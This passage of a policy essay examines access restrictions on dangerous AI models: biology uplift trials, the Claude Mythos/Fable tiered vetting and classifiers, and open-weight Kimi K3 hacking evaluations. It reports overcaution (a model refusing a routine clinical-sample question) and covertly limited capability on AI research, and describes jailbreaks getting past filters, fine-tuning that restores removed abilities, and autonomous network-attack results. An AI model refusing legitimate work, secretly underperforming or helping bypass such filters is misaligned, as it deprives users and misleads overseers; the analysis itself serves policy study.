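Google DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. The company announced it in May 2024 with a scientific paper but no code. Researchers could use the model free on a website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules. They therefore could not use it to test a new drug candidate, although Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, could. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that they could not check or build on the work. In November 2024 the company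 published the code and offered the weights to academics who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms.

The start-up Chai Discovery had already released a comparable model in September, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published another, Boltz-1, in November, which was free even for commercial use. The restrictions had mainly protected Isomorphic's commercial position for a few months. Nobody has shown that they prevented any misuse. Isomorphic was much like a designated user, except that its parent company had chosen it and it had no duty to make its medicines affordable.

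Evo 2 is an open-weight model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. They published the weights, the code and the training data, which excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. It was still useful for medicine. In one test, it distinguished harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy.

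Leaving out dangerous data can remove a hazard while keeping many of the benefits, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. James Black and colleagues did this in 2025 using genomes of viruses that infect humans, and the model regained some of the missing ability. Leaving out the data therefore protects more against casual users than against a skilled team with its own data and chips.

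### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Restricting a tool reduces misuse only if the tool would have made an attacker more likely to succeed. Early evidence on general-purpose models came mostly from written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

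*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

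Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining these results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

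The headline result is weak evidence that AI does not help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The conditions were easier than a real attacker's, since the researchers supplied the materials and an equipped laboratory, and tested the steps separately so that nobody had to carry a whole project through.

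Some commentators took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that view. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. One task required participants to choose the right materials, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 members of the AI group with a correct choice, but according to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original figures. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed later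 anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

The effect was much larger in work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, worked in only one of the two conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI models working alone often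 did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

This trial also has limits. The ten non-scientists took turns in a fixed rather than random order, all participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online. More importantly, answering questions correctly does not show that someone can complete an experiment. The results of the two trials are compatible if AI helps far more with knowledge than with physical work. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

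Both trials used models from 2025, so they probably understate what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. They also studied novices using general-purpose chatbots, while the designated-user proposal concerns specialised software that mainly helps people who already know some chemistry. Such software may add more to an expert's chance of success than to a novice's, because an expert can judge which suggestions are worth pursuing and has the skills to try them. However, far fewer people have that training.

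### General models that design proteins

The designated-user proposal assumes that the dangerous ability sits in a separate tool that a licensed laboratory can keep to itself, but this is becoming less true. Many medicines, including antibodies, are proteins that attach to a target in the body, and until recently designing one on a computer required specialised software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and ordinary programming.

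*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five targets, and specialised models then filled in the sequences and selected candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, achieved 19% in its original paper. In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and at least about two-thirds of the new versions still bound their targets. On one computer benchmark, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. None of these proteins is a medicine yet, and specialised software is still useful. But a licensing system that covers only specialised software would already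 fail to cover much of what general models can do.

General models can also help people rebuild a tool that its developer has withheld. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which an OpenAI model from June 2026, with some safeguards switched off, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that restrictions on a tool may fail if AI agents can reconstruct it from limited public information.

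One reply is to restrict the dangerous use instead of the software, by screening requests for hazardous biology and giving vetted scientists fuller access, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, for qualified customers only. Vetting extends the idea of a designated user from one laboratory to thousands of approved people. How well the approach works depends on the filters. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants said that safeguards had given them little difficulty in obtaining the information they needed.

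Stricter filters also block honest users. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which a molecular biologist asked six models the same routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The biologist scored the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question and one judge are too few to establish how often this happens. But if an open-weight model answers just as well, a refusal delays the honest scientist a little and hardly protects anyone.

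Screening by DNA synthesis companies is another defence, and it does not depend on which model an attacker used. But it does little against toxic chemicals, which do not require synthetic DNA.

### Patents and prices

A medicine can exist for years before most of the people who need it can afford it. Drug companies normally patent a new medicine for 20 years, and during that time they can charge what the richest markets will pay. Effective drug combinations against HIV became available in 1996, but in 2000 they still cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, far more than most people with HIV in Africa could afford. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year.

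This is a serious objection to any scheme that restricts the tool now and leaves the medicines to the market, but it is a weaker argument for publishing the tool. A company that finds a drug with free software can still patent it and has to pay for clinical trials, which account for much of the cost of development. Open software might bring in more competitors and so lower some prices, but it would not change the patent on any one medicine.

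Governments and companies have other ways to lower prices. The Medicines Patent Pool, which began in 2010 with United Nations backing, negotiates licences that let generic manufacturers supply poorer countries while the patent is still in force. World Trade Organization rules also allow a government to license a generic version without the patent holder's consent. A state that licensed a designated user could write such terms into the licence from the start, for example by requiring cheap generics in low-income countries. It would have more leverage at that stage than after the company had found a profitable drug. But strict price limits reduce the reward for developing a drug, so the state might have to pay for part of the research.

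### Whose diseases the designated user studies

Even with fair prices, people can receive only the medicines that somebody has looked for. A commercial laboratory has little reason to work on an illness whose patients are poor. If it is also the only laboratory allowed to use the best software, researchers elsewhere cannot fill the gap.

African drug-discovery researchers describe an alternative in *Stepping Up Medicinal Chemistry Capabilities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025). The Ersilia Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that brings data-science tools to poorer settings, developed ZairaChem with H3D, a drug-discovery centre at the University of Cape Town whose work includes malaria and tuberculosis. ZairaChem is a set of AI models that predict which compounds have drug-like properties. H3D could choose which diseases to work on and run the models itself. The researchers expect such tools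 to lower costs considerably for laboratories with few resources, and they suggest that selected African centres build up expertise that others can draw on.

Seger and colleagues' proposal does not rule this out, because it concerns high-risk systems and a model that helps rank malaria compounds may not be one. A regulator could leave such tools open and restrict only those that add substantially to the danger. But the two are hard to separate, because chemists routinely predict toxicity during drug development to know which compounds to avoid. Urbina's team misused a program its company had built to find medicines.

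If a tool is too risky to publish, outside scientists could send their problems to the designated user and receive candidate drugs. A public funder could reserve some of the capacity for neglected diseases. This would widen the choice of diseases without distributing the software. However, the scientists would still have to wait their turn, reveal their ideas to another laboratory and accept its decision about which requests are safe.

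Hosted access gives them more freedom, but the provider sets the terms. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 024* that in August 2026 Anthropic offered free places on a Claude plan to as many as 10,000 lead scientists at universities and non-profit institutes, but not to researchers in industry. The same month, OpenAI launched a life-sciences workbench that, Torres notes, runs entirely within one closed company. A tuberculosis laboratory could use either to pursue its own questions if it qualified, had a good internet connection and accepted that an American company could change the rules. A public body could negotiate guaranteed terms for such laboratories, including notice before the provider withdraws access and an independent appeal when a filter blocks legitimate work.

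## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model with two levels of access

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some legitimate ones, so someone has to decide who is exempt from it. Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable, which passes many questions about computer security and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to applicants it has checked.

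### From staged release to structured access

The best-known early attempt to release a model in stages began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose writing was unusually fluent for the time. OpenAI first published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's weights, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this staged release.

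In August 2019, before the last stage of the release, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2, which they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers send requests through an API. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. The developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy, which requires limiting what they can do with it and protecting it against anyone who would modify or copy it to escape those limits. The limits can differ from one user to another.

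### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

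The same ability could help attackers, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in Tolomia (2026), *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200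 partners*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Three days later, neither model was available. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its filters. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. Mythos at first returned only for a set of American organisations.

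Over the following months Anthropic relaxed the filters and widened the vetting. On 9 November it released new versions of both, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Three weeks later its chief executive changed course on future models, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Most attention went to another measure in the essay, a delay in training the next model, as in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

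OpenAI has a similar system for security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defences. The company limited one such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. OpenAI gives its security models separate names, as it does in biology with GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's vetting now covers more than Mythos, because approved security teams also get looser filters on the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

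### What a provider can do with a hosted model

The provider can first reduce risk by checking customers before they make any requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, requires an individual to show a passport or similar document and perhaps take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and state that it has certain security measures that make its account hard to take over. The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

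| Level of access | Who can have it | What it allows in security work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anyone with a paid plan | Everyday secure programming and, since September 2026, finding flaws in source code | None needed |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Two days |
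| Red Team Access | Organisations with proof of expertise, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, including writing exploits | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | The highest-risk authorised testing | None set; the US government takes part in the review |

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw. The three lower rows of the table are tiers of the verification programme, and all of them include Mythos. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

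Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to check whether a customer's request or the model's answer is dangerous. To build the biology classifier, staff wrote rules that separate permitted from restricted topics, asked experts to comment on them, and trained the classifier on examples that followed the rules.

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets its security classifier to err towards blocking. The company explains that the classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, some that are probably innocent. If somebody finds a small gap in the filter, the request that gets through will most likely be a harmless one from this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would block honest users more often.

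When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers it instead, and the user is told. Security questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This is better than a refusal for an honest user. How much it protects against a dishonest one depends on how much weaker the replacement model is. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, so the switch withholds much of the ability, but not all. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards.

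Some attacks show up only across many requests, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Business customers disliked the rule. The company has since developed a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated checks still run, and the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets but guards less well against misuse by the customer.

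Finally, the provider can narrow or end access for one account or, as in June, for every account worldwide. It can also repair a filter after release, as Anthropic did before Fable returned.

In the formula for marginal risk, filters reduce Δp (the added chance that an attacker succeeds) for a very large number of users. Vetting reduces q (the share of users who intend harm) among the few people with fuller access and preserves D (the harm that defenders prevent). A provider that gave everyone the same access would have to weaken its protection against attackers or limit what defenders can do.

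### How well the filters work

Before the June launch, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a series of undisguised hacking tasks, and the classifiers stopped it from making any progress. Tests in which people tried to get round the classifiers are more informative. Anthropic offered rewards to outside hackers, who spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. One external partner sent harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people who use them.

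The Amazon finding exposed a failure of the filters, although its seriousness is open to dispute. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. By this account, the failure added almost no risk. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

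A government had nevertheless considered the report serious enough to justify shutting down a product, and there was no agreed scale for checking that judgement. Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed one. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it.

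Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from testers whose results Anthropic chose to report. It also measures how well the filters block tricks rather than how much harm they prevent, which depends on how many criminals give up, move to another model or buy access from a reseller who ignores the rules. The pause in November is another reason for caution. In June the company called its safeguards robust enough for a general release, but by the end of November it wanted better ones before releasing anything new. The two statements are compatible if the next models are more dangerous, but in that case filters that are adequate for one generation may not be adequate for the next.

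### What the filters cost honest users

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes everyone who uses Fable to write emails or spreadsheets, so the rate for biologists and security engineers could be much higher. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions involve biology or security, the filters could interrupt all 40 and the overall rate would still be only 4%.

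Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development.

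Security engineers had more trouble. The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that programmers would get about 60% fewer interruptions from the security filters, partly because Fable could now look for flaws in software, though it still could not write exploits for them.

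Benchmarks show roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific computing in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Most users therefore lose very little by using Fable, but people in a few professions can't use it for most of the work they wanted it for.

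Vetting is supposed to help those people, but Anthropic warns approved security teams that the filters may still block some work their tier allows.

### Whether Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict

All these drawbacks are easier to justify if Mythos really was a large advance. Some critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several security tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

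Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Part of the earlier confusion arose because some tests had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

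The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million worth of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantage may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

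Other disputes are about how realistic the tests were. Supporters of the restriction often cited a test in which Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier Claude model. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that the test used an imitation of Firefox without critical defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. This is a fair criticism of the 72% figure, but Epoch AI's index does not depend on that figure. ExploitBench, one of the tests that contributed most to the index result, keeps standard defences switched on.

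In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin puts the odds at 50/50, but argues that the size of the jump matters less than what the model can do and where the trend is heading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then performed well above that trend.

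The case for restricting models' ability to exploit flaws therefore looks good, at least temporarily. Epoch AI thinks that wide availability would probably have forced defenders to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, a typical leading model would catch up around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the uncertainty, though the timing would differ for open-weight models. The case for restricting the search for flaws was weaker, and Anthropic made a similar distinction in September, when it let Fable users look for flaws but not write exploits.

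### Who gets vetted access

All eleven original outside partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are among the richest companies in the world. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a programme that limits Mythos to a few major technology companies. Axios reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. A security firm with the best model can outdo a rival that lacks it, so Anthropic's choices affect competition as well as safety.

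The usual reply is that these companies write the software everyone else runs. A repair to Windows, Linux or a web browser also protects a clinic in Kenya that has no part in Glasswing. Sharing results in this way, as the AlphaFold database does, is probably the strongest argument for starting with large companies. A browser's own engineers can protect more people in a few weeks than thousands of users working separately could in the same time.

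But the clinic may run a local firm's patient-record system, which no Glasswing partner will check. The clinic also has to install each repair before attackers work out which flaw it fixes. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than others can fix them. Having many repairs to install can also burden an organisation with one technician.

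Anthropic has given smaller defenders several ways to benefit from Mythos. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access from the start, and in August the company announced a fund of $35 million in usage credits for them, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. It now runs on Mythos, so a firm can benefit from the stronger model without direct access to it. The earlier version, which used the weaker Opus 4.8, helped fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

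Since October, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. This is a real improvement, but it came six months after large companies got access, and the estimated lead over the trend was about seven months. Higher tiers remain closed to individuals. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a report or a client's reference. Each condition is a reasonable check on honesty and skill, but together they favour firms in countries where certificates, registries and reference clients are readily available.

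Nationality has been a harder barrier to overcome. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, but after the export controls, access to Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations. In September, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. The November announcement mentions no nationality limit for applicants, but the US government still helps review every application for the top tier. An electricity company outside the United States therefore needs the US government's cooperation to test its own grid with top-tier access.

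### Who makes the decision

Anthropic wrote the rules, runs the checks and hears the complaints. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision.

When Fable 5 came out, it had hidden limits on its usefulness for AI research, which is also the business of Anthropic's competitors. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it reversed the policy. The reversal came the day after launch, so public pressure worked. But people can object only to a restriction they know about, so any outside check requires at least that users are told whenever a filter sends their request elsewhere, as Anthropic does for security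 and biology. The filters against distillation raise a similar question, because they stop others from copying dangerous abilities and also protect Anthropic's lead.

The export controls showed that the company does not decide entirely alone, but they also showed the weakness of relying on a government to check it. One government acted within days on the basis of a single report, and users everywhere lost a service for almost three weeks without having any say.

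In Anthropic's defence, it could not have waited for an international body in April, because none had the authority to vet users. It had to decide what to do with a model that already existed, and selling the model openly would also have been one company's decision. Anthropic suggested at the time that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such large security projects. It has since promised the US government early access to new models and their safeguards, and asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

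Amodei goes further in the November essay, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could tell the public whether the filters are as good as the company reports, and a regulator could use their findings when hearing appeals from people rejected in the vetting. Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough to end the pause, and will do so until a law gives that power to someone else.

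## Kimi K3: what follows when a model's weights are published

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because no customer had a copy. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, gave up that option when it put the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It had announced K3 on 16 July and offered hosted access first. The Decoder reported that K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. In October Moonshot introduced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after trying to remove some of its hacking ability.

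### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban customers, repair filters or withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing a model with dangerous capabilities therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

People who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they can also weaken it by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. A licence can forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce against someone who has a private copy.

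Users of a published model pay only for the computing, and no provider can slow them down or close their accounts.

Running a model as large as K3 still takes far more memory than a typical laptop has. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the newer version at 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The model uses only about 104 billion weights at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each answer, but the rest must still be available. Most people who want to run K3 independently will therefore rent servers or use a company that hosts it. Those companies could restore some oversight by checking their customers, but a customer turned away by one host can try another.

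### K3 in British and American tests

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due. CAISI (2026) describes two main tests.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives one of these flaws, tries to turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

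"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares K3 with the most capable American models and with GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

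| | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Kimi K3 (open weights) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Even K3's low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the first few attempts might alert defenders. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs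 it to and gives it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. The table therefore exaggerates K3's disadvantage for an ordinary criminal, who can use all of K3's ability but only part of a closed model's.

The institutes' evaluation was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. But Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports their findings. It found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. On Irregular's hardest set of tests, K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

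### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models' lead over open ones gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without the filters. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of that lead in hacking, putting it at four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a lead of six to ten months over open models released between January and September 2025.

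AISI measured the lag by matching each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar performance. On 70 short tasks, ranging from the level of a technically trained beginner to that of an expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 did less well, and its closest match was Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even at release.

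The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper model, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

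AISI also did not tune the open models for best performance, so it probably understated their ability slightly. It tested only hacking, and the lag may differ in biology. Even within security, the result depends on the task. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, was competitive with closed models one or two months older on structured security tasks, but did worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

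A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of tasks models can handle. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long.

In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would show the sudden improvement seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring. This became largely clear with Moonshot's next release.

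### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

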